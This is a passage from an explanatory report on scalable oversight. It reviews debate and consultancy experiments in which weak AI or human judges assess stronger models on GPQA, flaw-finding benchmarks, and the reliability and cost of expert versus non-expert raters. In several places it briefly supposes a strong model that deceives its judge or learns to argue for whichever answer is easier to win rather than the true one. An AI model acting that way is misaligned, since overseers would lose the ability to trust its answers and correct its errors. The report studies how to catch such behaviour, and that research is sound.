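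Two other groups read debates and answered before any discussion, which allows a better estimate of debate's effect. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, weighted by the sizes their percentages imply, it rose from about 48% to about 59%, so debate seems to have helped people without subject knowledge by roughly ten points. Discussion added almost nothing, but combining several judges' votes after the debate, with more weight for more confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

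Judges' confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the novice biology trial, where people who claimed to be certain were usually wrong. Carro's judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could keep the confident judgments and send the rest elsewhere, but about one in four of those kept would still be wrong.

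These results do not meet Recchia's challenge, because the consultant in this experiment also argued for an assigned answer. Several other AI models answered the same questions without debate, and the leading commercial ones were right roughly 85% to 93% of the time. A person who accepted such a model's answer would have done far better than one who chose an answer after reading the debate. Debate might still be useful if a model could not be trusted to give its honest answer, but the experiment did not test that.

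People may also hold strong opinions about a subject they don't understand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges rated statements about COVID-19 as true or false from the debaters' arguments alone. The debaters could cite scientific evidence, but the judges could not read the sources. Such judges may have to overcome a mistaken belief as well as a lack of knowledge, whereas few people already have an opinion about the products of an organic reaction.

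Debate with human judges on GPQA questions appears to be untested. Carro's statements are the closest substitute, but one of them depended on whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever been in service, which anyone could check online in a minute. Her judges improved on questions they had not looked up, but judges of a GPQA debate would face questions that people usually miss even after searching the web.

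## Experiments in which a weaker model plays the non-expert

Researchers have tested debate on GPQA questions with AI models as judges. A weak language model stands in for the non-expert, and a stronger one stands in for the system the non-expert would supervise. Kenton and colleagues ran the largest of the early experiments in 2024 and chose model judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. They drew 128 questions from each of nine sets, 1,152 in all. Having one person judge every question once would cost about $20,000 at the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers. Comparing six procedures with up to four judges took about five million calls to AI models.

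Model judges also make repeated tests easier. Someone who has read a debate about a question can't then answer it as if they hadn't, but a model keeps no memory between runs. Experimenters can therefore give the same judge the same question under every procedure, as long as the developer keeps that model available.

### How the procedure works

For example, the experimenters keep the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer to the earlier chemistry question about the arrangement around a carbon atom. They can then use the question in several ways.

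| Procedure | What the strong model does | What the weak model does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nothing | Picks an answer alone |
| Consultancy | Defends the right answer in one run and the wrong one in another | Asks questions, then picks |
| Debate | Two copies defend opposite answers | Reads the debate, then picks |
| Open consultancy | Defends the answer it prefers | Asks questions, then picks |
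| Open debate | One copy defends the answer the model prefers, the other opposes it | Reads the debate, then picks |

Consultancies and debates last three rounds, and Kenton's version limits each turn to 150 words. The weak model's verdict is then scored against the answer key. If it decides that the arrangement flips, it is marked wrong, however convincing the argument was.

For the open procedures, Kenton's team reused existing conversations. They asked the strong model each question directly, then selected the runs in which it had defended the same answer. The model agreed with the answer in these runs, but it was still following an instruction to defend it.

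### Debate compared with simpler procedures

The strong model was Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, all long since surpassed by newer models. Five of the nine question sets, including GPQA and MMLU, had no text hidden from the judge. Three had a text hidden from the judge, including a version of GPQA in which only the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the right answer. The last set combined text and images.

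Debate beat ordinary consultancy on the sets without hidden text, although Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a low bar. The results were mixed when they compared debate with the judge's unaided answers.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
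| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. With four judges, at least one p-value as low as 0.037 would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence. The researchers suspect that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from because it was judging copies of itself. They treat the other two judges as the most informative and conclude that debate had little or no benefit. They also suggest that the judges' training had prepared them better for answering questions directly than for judging debates.

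Debate did better on the sets where the text was hidden from the judge, beating both consultancy and unaided answers for every judge except Gemma. But all four judges did best when they could read the text themselves. This suggests that even weak models could use a relevant source, although these results combine GPQA with two easier reading tasks.

In the open procedures, the strong model preferred the right answer 84% of the time on the sets without hidden text. In open consultancy, the judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they caught far more of its errors but also rejected more of its right answers. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, since the strongest judge was about equally accurate with debate and consultancy on the sets without hidden text, and the weaker judges did worse with debate.

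These effects can cancel out. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a judge accepts 90% of right answers and catches 10% of errors in open consultancy, and accepts 85% and catches 35% in open debate. If the strong model is right 84% of the time, the judge is right about 77% of the time either way. If the strong model is right only 60% of the time, the judge is right 58% of the time with open consultancy and 65% with open debate.

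Debate could be a better source of training data than open consultancy even when average accuracy is equal. If developers rewarded the strong model whenever it convinced the judge, open consultancy would reward its wrong answers about as often as its right ones, so training would do little to correct its mistakes. Nobody trained a model on the verdicts in this experiment, so the effect of such training is untested.

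### More capable judges and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the outcome of a debate changes with the abilities of the judge and the debaters. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, using the Elo system from chess. If J is the judge's rating and D is the debaters', the chance that the judge picks the right answer is

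1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a judge rated 100 points higher than the debaters is right 64% of the time.

On TruthfulQA, questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, judging ratings rose with general ability, while debating ratings stayed flat. The pattern was similar for stories and logic problems, but both ratings were mostly flat on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Engels and colleagues consider these results promising because they suggest that a good judge could remain effective against very persuasive models. Kenton's results also support this, since stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate. But people's judging ability will not rise with each new generation of models, so their accuracy might stay the same.

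In a second, less encouraging calculation, the researchers estimated how often debate would succeed if the most capable model were 400 points above the initial judge in general ability, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The estimated success rate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who picks a side at random. The other three tasks had rates of 9.4% to 13.5%, but random choices almost never succeed in those, so debate's higher rate does not make it the safest method.

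Recchia and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the finding that more capable judges do better. All the judges faced questions of the same difficulty, so the more capable ones may already have known more of the answers. Suppose a weak judge scores 55% alone and 65% after a debate, while a strong judge scores 80% alone and 82% after. The strong judge's final score is higher, but the debate raised it by only two points, compared with ten for the weak judge.

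More capable judges were generally more accurate in Kenton's results too, but on questions without hidden text, the most capable judge did worse after a debate than by itself. Experimenters could address the objection by giving stronger judges harder questions, so that every judge has the same unaided accuracy. Any remaining difference would then be better evidence of skill in judging arguments.

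### Whether the judge finds the actual error

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason and still be scored as correct. *FindTheFlaws* lets researchers check for this on GPQA Diamond. For each of 191 questions, it provides a correct step-by-step solution and a flawed one that ends in a wrong answer, and it records the step where the first error occurs. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts, most of them with PhDs, revised the majority. They tried to make each error subtle enough to deceive a non-expert with time to search the web.

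The project then showed five AI models one solution at a time and asked whether it was correct. When a solution was flawed, another model checked whether each of the five had identified the recorded error.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Recorded error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 68.1% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 74.9% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.7% | 95.8% | 53.4% |
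| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1% | 92.1% | 65.4% |
| o3-mini | 55.5% | 95.8% | 61.8% |

OpenAI's o3-mini rejected almost every flawed solution, but in about a third of all cases it did so without identifying the recorded error. Some of these mismatches may come from the test itself, since a model that saw both solutions, labeled as correct and flawed, agreed with the experts about the first error only 73.8% of the time.

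The models also rejected many correct solutions. This had a limited effect on their scores because half the solutions were flawed, but it would matter much more when supervising a model that was usually right. If o3-mini judged such a model, one that was right 95% of the time, and its acceptance and rejection rates matched those in the table, only about 58% of its verdicts would be correct. It would catch nearly every error, but most of the solutions it rejected would be correct.

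Researchers could use the same records to study how debaters win. Judges might be less accurate on harder questions because they can't follow honest arguments, or because both debaters resort to misleading ones. Accuracy scores don't separate these causes, but researchers who know where the error is can check whether the honest debater pointed to it. The difference matters in training because a model rewarded for winning may learn to defend whichever answer is easier to argue for, even if it rates the other as more likely to be correct.

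### Specialists who rule out options in their own field

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a method for questions that span several fields, where no single expert knows the answer. For example, if a patient has four possible diagnoses, each from a different branch of medicine, a cardiologist may be unable to name the disease but can say that it isn't a heart condition. For each question, the researchers would pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the answer is the option in that specialist's field. The reply either identifies the right answer or rules out one wrong option.

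These exclusions are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. With four options, a model that answers wrongly has picked one of three wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random. The model will therefore land on the excluded option in a third of its errors. If it picks the excluded option on 10% of questions, its error rate is about 30% and its accuracy about 70%. For K options, where q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option, the formula is

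accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

An exclusion carries less information than a full answer, so for a model that is 60% accurate on four-option questions, researchers need about 4.3 exclusions to match the precision of one full answer. The calculation also magnifies mistaken exclusions. If the true accuracy is 70% and 2% of the exclusions rule out the right answer, the estimate is about 66%.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on GPQA with GPT-5-nano, which scored 59.5% against the full answer key. Their estimates of its accuracy, using 120 exclusions per run, averaged 59.2% over three runs. The match was this close partly by luck, because a single run had a standard error of about nine points. Combining 120 full answers with 360 exclusions reduced the standard error to about three points, but the resulting estimate of 65% was further from 59.5%.

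The researchers generated the exclusions from the answer key, without specialists, so the test supports the formula but does not show that experts can rule out options reliably. GPQA also suits the method poorly, because the options for a question usually belong to the same field. In the isomer question, whose answer is 16, the options are all numbers, and no specialist is responsible for just one of them. A set of medical abstracts grouped by type of disease suits the method better. On that set, exclusions gave 68.8% accuracy, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels, but these exclusions were also simulated.

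The researchers also used exclusions to guide an automated search for better ways of combining several model calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and the medical abstracts. But the researchers tried two ways of turning exclusions into scores and reported whichever worked better, which may make the method look somewhat stronger than it is.

### When the strong model is almost always right

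The best models now answer about 95% of GPQA Diamond correctly, so a judge can rarely do better than to accept every answer. These models also make only about ten errors on the 198 questions, too few to measure reliably what share a judge would catch. Researchers can increase the number of errors in several ways, but each makes the experiment less realistic.

Researchers can get as many errors as they want by telling the strong model to defend wrong answers, but a model trained to be honest may argue badly for an answer it would not have chosen. Assigned errors also fall on easy and hard questions alike, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to come on harder ones. This is probably why Kenton's judges were less accurate when the consultant defended a wrong answer it had chosen than when it defended one the researchers had assigned. Experiments with assigned errors may therefore overestimate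 how many real errors a judge would catch.

Assigning wrong answers also changes how much the judge should trust the model. *FindTheFlaws* includes medical questions on which clinicians reviewed GPT-4's answers. One clinician reviewed every question, and the others shared the second reviews. Partway through, the researchers told them that the model got only 20% of the questions right. The first clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while the others' agreement showed no clear change. If some judges respond to a model's reputation in this way, results from a consultant known to be wrong half the time may not apply to one that people expect to be right.

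In 2024, Roger proposed a stricter kind of open consultancy that would let the model choose its answer and then train it to convince the judge. Recchia and colleagues agree that this would be harder for an oversight method to beat. It would avoid half-hearted arguments but would not fix the shortage of errors.

Planting errors, as in *FindTheFlaws*, lets researchers control what is wrong with each solution. But the errors that experts and GPT-4 invented may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive its judge or that learned to argue through debate training.

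Researchers can also supervise an older model and use an even weaker one as the judge. The older model chooses its own answers and makes natural mistakes, which is more realistic than assigning it errors. But its mistakes may be easier to find, for example if it contradicts itself under questioning.

Harder questions let researchers test current models without instructing them to give wrong answers, but the answer keys become less trustworthy. For its medical set, *FindTheFlaws* chose mostly questions that GPT-4 had missed. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians gave the answer in the key. The questions may have been very difficult, the key may have been wrong, or the clinicians may have followed British practice on questions written for American exams. The project marked all 97, nearly a third of the set, as unreliable.

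### How far a weak model resembles a person

A weak model may have seen the questions during training. If it remembers an answer, it can pick the right side of a debate without following the arguments, which raises its final score. Comparing that score with its unaided score removes much of this advantage, but can still understate the benefit of debate, because debate can't improve an answer the model already remembers.

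The model judges in Kenton's experiment could not search the web. On questions with a hidden text, a tool checked whether the debaters' quotations appeared in it, but nothing checked their claims about chemistry or physics. A person with a browser could look up those claims and might expose a false one, though searching often made Recchia's participants more confident in wrong answers. Results from model judges therefore provide little evidence about combining debate with web research.

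A weak model also has different gaps from a human non-expert. A physicist reading about organic chemistry may reason carefully but not know what the terms mean. A weak model has probably been trained on a lot of chemistry and can use the terms fluently, but it may lose track of an argument after a few steps. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on logic problems in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opposing argument. A physicist might have followed that correction but could miss a chemical error that the model would recognize.

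Model judges have other biases that may differ from people's. Kenton's judges often favored an answer because of its position, more so in debates than in other procedures. The Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 as a less persuasive debater than its abilities suggested, possibly because they favored arguments from Gemini models. Randomizing the order of the answers balances out the position bias, and using judges from several developers would help with any bias toward their own models.

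Human and model judges can also respond differently to the same kind of debate. Carro and colleagues' human judges gained about ten points, but weaker AI models did not correct their judgments through debate, according to the title of their paper. Results with model judges are therefore not enough reason to adopt or abandon a method intended for people. The method might help people even if it doesn't help models, and a model might benefit from an argument that a person couldn't follow.

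The best-supported conclusion is that hearing both sides helps a judge catch errors. Kenton found this with model judges, and Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern when people read arguments for both answers before questioning the AI. Kenton's judges also became worse at accepting right answers, but the people in Recchia's experiment did not, so this effect may depend on the judge or the procedure. Neither experiment showed a consistent gain in overall accuracy over open consultancy.

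The earlier arithmetic on when overruling a model helps holds for any judge. The size of debate's benefit is harder to generalize from models to people. So is the rise in judging skill that Engels measured, because a person's ability to judge graduate chemistry depends on training that a general rating of AI models does not measure.

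## What the gap implies for recruiting raters

GPQA's results suggest that requiring a doctorate in any field is not enough when a company recruits people to rate chemistry answers, because GPQA's highly educated non-experts still missed about two-thirds of the questions. A doctorate in physics is good evidence that someone can rate physics answers, but poor evidence that they can tell which of two chemistry answers is right, even though they may be able to read a chemistry paper. A doctorate in the right field doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since GPQA's experts missed about a third of the questions in their own fields.

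### What the scores predict for pairs of answers

Raters often compare two answers instead of choosing among four options. Suppose that exactly one of the two is right. Under the know-or-guess assumption, a rater who knows a share *s* of the answers will choose correctly with a probability of

s + (1 − s) / 2

GPQA's chance-corrected scores give *s* = 0.12 for non-experts and 0.53 for experts. Non-experts would therefore mislabel 44% of pairs and experts 23%. Even the experts' error rate could harm a reward model, since swapping just 16% of labels halved the smaller reward model's margin in Wu's experiment.

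The employer could also give each pair to several non-experts and take the majority choice. If *n* raters are each right 56% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with a probability of about

Φ(0.06√n / 0.496)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.496 is the square root of 0.56 × 0.44. This first reaches the experts' 77% with 37 raters. If we use the adjusted expert score of 74%, one expert is right on 83% of pairs, and it takes 61 non-experts to match that.

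Voting on this scale would be expensive. Zhang's non-STEM novices earned $28 an hour, so hiring 37 of them for an hour would cost $1,036, about ten times what GPQA paid an expert per hour. Skilled non-experts would probably charge more than novices.

The figure of 37 also depends on how the non-experts reached 34%, which can't be determined from GPQA's scores. If they knew none of the answers but could always rule out one wrong option, then when shown one right and one wrong answer, they would recognize the wrong one a third of the time and guess otherwise. They would be right on 67% of pairs, and five of them voting would match one expert. But if they knew 20% of the answers and found the wrong options tempting on the other questions, they would pick the right option on those questions 17.5% of the time and each wrong one 27.5% of the time. If they chose between the two answers in a pair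 in the same proportions, they would be right on only 51% of pairs overall, and it would take the votes of more than 1,000 of them to match one expert.

### Why more votes may not help

All these figures depend on the raters' mistakes being independent, but the raters all read the same two answers and probably many of the same search results. A wrong answer that is persuasive, or that agrees with a rule most educated people half remember, will mislead many of them at once.

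Suppose non-experts have an 80% chance of being right on two-fifths of the pairs and a 40% chance on the other three-fifths, where a common misconception favors the wrong answer. A single rater is right 56% of the time, a majority of three is right 57% of the time, and a majority of 37 is right only 46% of the time. With still more raters, accuracy falls toward 40%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the misleading pairs. An employer who saw the small gain from three raters and paid for more would make the labels worse.

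Agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), people and AI models labeled text by theme, and an independent expert compared the labels without knowing their source. The human coders agreed fairly well about when to use the label "Unit Planning", but the expert endorsed 79% of the AI models' uses of it and none of the three disputed human ones. Three cases are very few, but they illustrate how two people can agree reliably because they share an overly narrow reading.

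Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a more favorable example of pooling in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a study of when a language model can outperform all the people whose writing it learned from. They trained a small language model on simple sentences about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who each made random mistakes. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

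This worked because the mistakes were spread across many wrong answers, so the right one was still the most common. In a pairwise comparison, every mistake is a vote for the same wrong answer, and a group of raters who are each right 20% of the time will almost always choose that wrong answer. Abreu and colleagues doubt that real non-experts make independent errors, since people outside a field often share misconceptions about it.

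### Answering a question and rating an answer

The 56% estimate may be too low for raters, because a finished answer usually includes an explanation with claims they can check.

In literary translation, readers can often recognize good work that they could not produce. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"*, recruited 15 avid readers to compare published translations of recent novels with AI translations. When the readers saw passages of about 300 words side by side, they preferred the professional's version in 522 of 772 comparisons. Their preference was weaker when they read long excerpts separately. They chose the human version 19 times out of 30, which could be chance. They correctly identified which of two long excerpts came from an AI only 17 times out of 30. Short side-by-side comparisons may therefore help raters notice differences.

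A novel is written for readers, so their preferences are part of what makes a translation good, but preferences don't affect the outcome of a chemical reaction. A rater who knows no chemistry has to judge an explanation by features such as clarity and confidence, which a wrong explanation can also have.

Convincing wrong explanations can cancel the benefit of having explanations to check. Suppose non-experts compare pairs of explanations, one right and one wrong, and find the mistake in 30% of the wrong ones. If they guess on the remaining pairs, they will choose correctly 65% of the time, well above 56%. But if the wrong explanations are more convincing, and the raters choose them in 65% of the remaining pairs, accuracy falls to 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.35), or about 55%. An employer can't tell from GPQA's scores which case applies, and would have to test non-experts on pairs of finished answers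 that experts have already checked.

### When experts and non-experts rate the same work

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, re-examined a claim that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers without translation qualifications ranked a human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. On texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals rated the human translation clearly above Microsoft's. The non-experts also rated it higher, but by only about a third as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. An employer who had hired only the non-experts could have concluded that Microsoft's system translated as well as a person.

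Toral and colleagues also measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.254 for the two professionals and 0.130 for the non-experts. There were only five raters, so these figures could partly reflect the particular people involved.

Larger studies have had similar results. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, rated machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little. The paper reports a suggested explanation, that people who don't notice subtle errors tend to accept the translation as it is.

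For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators marked and classified individual errors. Their results ranked the translation systems quite differently from crowd workers' ratings and showed a large gap in quality between human and machine translations. Simpler rating methods did not show that gap even when professionals used them, so hiring professionals was not enough on its own. An employer who hires specialists but asks only for an overall score may waste much of what they know.

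Two other comparisons cover AI-written text. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had laypeople and clinically trained experts rate emotional-support replies on three qualities, labeled Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. *Rating Roulette* (2025) analyzed existing ratings of machine-written summaries, where experts and crowd workers agreed most on relevance, though still not much.

| Work rated | Experts with each other | Non-experts with each other | Experts with non-experts |
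|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, Toral and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.13 | – |
| Emotional support, Soothe | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Emotional support, Reframe | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Emotional support, Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Summaries, relevance | 0.40 | – | 0.25 |

The studies used different statistics, so the rows are not directly comparable. In the emotional-support rows, the last column compares the average lay rating with the average expert rating, while the column before it compares individual laypeople with each other. Averaging removes personal quirks, which helps explain how the lay average could agree moderately with the expert average when individual laypeople barely agreed with each other. On Endorse, the two averages agreed about as well as the two experts agreed with each other, so paying for experts would have gained little.

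The closest comparison to rating science answers is a survey in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026). In it, 192 laypeople, most with some university education, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees read one-sentence research conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". They rated how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, both on five-point scales.

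Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the conclusions about 0.2 points less credible than laypeople did, and 0.3 to 0.5 points less widely applicable. Participants with graduate degrees in other subjects did not differ significantly from laypeople on either measure. This fits the idea that people are cautious about a claim because they know the field, not because they have a higher degree. However, the survey included only about 39 of these participants, split into two groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference. It also had no answer key, so it does not establish that the specialists' lower ratings were more accurate.

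### How far experts agree

Employers who pay for specialists will still get conflicting labels. Under the know-or-guess model, two GPQA experts comparing pairs of answers would choose the same one about 64% of the time, even though every pair has one right answer. Real rating tasks also involve judgment about what makes an answer good, which gives raters another reason to disagree.

Some of the best data on expert disagreement comes from medicine. For HealthBench, a test of AI models on health conversations, physicians judged whether a model's reply met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had only two graders.

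Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement, because differences in strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. Removing the votes of the seven physicians who stood out most lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation depended on the individual case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times higher when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing information might therefore help more than replacing raters, but Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

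Agreement can be lower when experts give an overall score. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored AI tools for medical research. Their scores differed by an average of 13.8 points, and they put the tools in the same quality category only 37% of the time. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI answers to management problems, and the average correlation between two experts' ratings was only 0.158. The correlation was low partly because the experts gave almost every answer high marks, so their ratings varied little.

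*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that translators who marked individual errors had pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, which it describes as significantly better than with simpler scoring methods.

A less senior specialist may be enough for some tasks. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians checked the same medical answers against lists of criteria. The first group was mostly residents, who are still in training, and the second was fully qualified physicians. They agreed substantially, though less so on plausible answers that left important details unstated, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. An employer could give residents the routine criteria and save the borderline answers for senior staff.

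### Recruitment and pay in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI went well beyond checking qualifications when it recruited for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a test of AI models on real office work in 44 occupations. Applicants needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and a record of promotion or professional recognition. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those selected averaged 14 years' experience.

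OpenAI then had people in the relevant occupation compare the work of AI models and professionals without being told who had produced it. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. Each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. If each comparison took one hour at GPQA's rate of almost $100 an hour, testing one model would cost nearly $200,000.

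HealthBench drew on 262 physicians. The people hired for these two projects tested finished models, which may take only a few thousand careful judgments. Training can require far more labels, so recruiting this thoroughly is harder to afford.

Elon Musk's company xAI also moved toward using specialists to train its chatbot, Grok. Its "AI tutors" label data and improve Grok's answers. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), citing Business Insider, reported in September that xAI had laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team. The team was the company's largest, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. xAI told staff in an email, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". It announced that it would immediately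 expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance.

In June 2026, Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok* reported that xAI had temporarily stopped hiring specialists, at least partly because its human resources department could not process all the applicants. The company had also laid off more tutors in March. xAI's announcements included no measurements of the quality of specialists' labels, so neither the original change nor the pause is good evidence about it.

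Specialists do not always earn much more than other raters. Entrepreneur mentions that xAI's tutors earn up to $65 an hour, but does not separate specialists from generalists. This is less than GPQA's experts earned, but more than the $50 an hour Zhang's STEM participants received. Ferstler's readers earned $27.50 an hour, about as much as Zhang's non-STEM group. If these rates are typical, an expert costs roughly two to four times as much per hour as a general rater, far less than the cost of 37 votes.

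### Ways to assign the work

Employers can also change what they ask raters to do and which labels they keep. The know-or-guess model gives a rough comparison of these options, assuming that raters make mistakes independently and that those who abstain know exactly when they are guessing.

| Arrangement | Labels kept per 100 pairs | Share of kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One non-expert | 100 | 56% |
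| One expert | 100 | 77% |
| Majority of three experts | 100 | 86% |
| Two non-experts, keeping only agreements | 51 | 62% |
| Two experts, keeping only agreements | 64 | 92% |
| One non-expert who abstains when unsure | 12 | 100% |
| One expert who abstains when unsure | 53 | 100% |

Matching each question to a specialist in the subject is the most direct response to GPQA's results. A second experiment by Abreu and colleagues supports using many narrow experts. The researchers divided their fictional facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert accurate knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts, the model trained on their writing answered almost every question correctly.

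The result depended on experts mostly keeping to what they knew, and the model became more accurate as they did so more strictly. At the strictest setting, an expert's chance of writing about a fact equaled their accuracy in that area. At the loosest, experts had a one in five chance of writing about a fact even in areas where they knew nothing.

Questions that span two fields are harder because neither specialist knows the whole answer. Abreu and colleagues tested a model on questions that combined facts from two experts. Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The data were synthetic, and the model learned from written facts rather than preferences, so the experiments support the principle of matching but don't show how much an employer would gain from it.

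There is less evidence from real raters. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when grading cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so the test was too weak to rule out a benefit. Also, many of the conversations being graded were about general medicine, where matching raters to their specialty should matter less than in organic chemistry.

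Employers can check a match by screening applicants with questions whose answers are known, but short tests are unreliable. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 14, about 15% of non-experts would pass and about 16% of experts would fail. With 50 pairs and a pass mark of 34, both error rates fall to about 6%, but the test takes 25 hours at half an hour per pair. The questions must also be new and their answers correct.

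In this model, letting raters skip the pairs they would have guessed removes wrong labels without losing information. An expert who must label all 100 pairs gets about 77 right and 23 wrong. Skipping the 47 guesses removes about 23 right labels and 23 wrong ones, leaving 53 that the expert knows. A non-expert who skips guesses leaves only 12. At half an hour per pair, with GPQA's rate for experts and Zhang's for non-experts, each known label would cost about $94 from an expert and $117 from a non-expert.

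Real raters do not know exactly when they are guessing, and Zhang's web-only novices were badly overconfident. Letting raters abstain therefore works better with experts, provided that the employer does not pay per label, which rewards guessing. Abstaining can also leave the hardest questions unlabeled, which is a problem if the model most needs training on those questions.

Some raters will choose "I don't know" often. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters called 39 of 96 pairs of answers equally good. When they had a preference, it matched an AI judge's ranking by correctness in 41 of 57 cases, or 72%. If they had been forced to choose in the tied cases and had matched the judge half the time, agreement would have fallen to 63%. A tie is not the same as "I don't know", so an employer would learn more by offering raters both choices.

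AI help is the cheapest option, and AI graders can come close to experts. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. In *What Users Cannot See*, AI judges' ratings matched the experts' average more closely than the average lay rating did. But AI graders can share a bias. Those that Ferstler and colleagues tested all favored the machine translations that readers liked less. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 rated the scientific conclusions about a point more credible than laypeople did, which put its ratings even further from the specialists'.

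An employer might have people rate first without AI and send a pair to a specialist only when the rater and the AI disagree. This works poorly if the first rater is a non-expert. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of pairs and the non-expert on 56%, with independent mistakes. They would disagree on about 45% of pairs, but the AI would be wrong in only about 6% of those, barely more than its overall error rate of 5%. The specialist would review almost half the pairs and find few AI errors. An expert first rater would disagree with the AI on 26% of pairs, and the AI would be wrong in about 15% of those.
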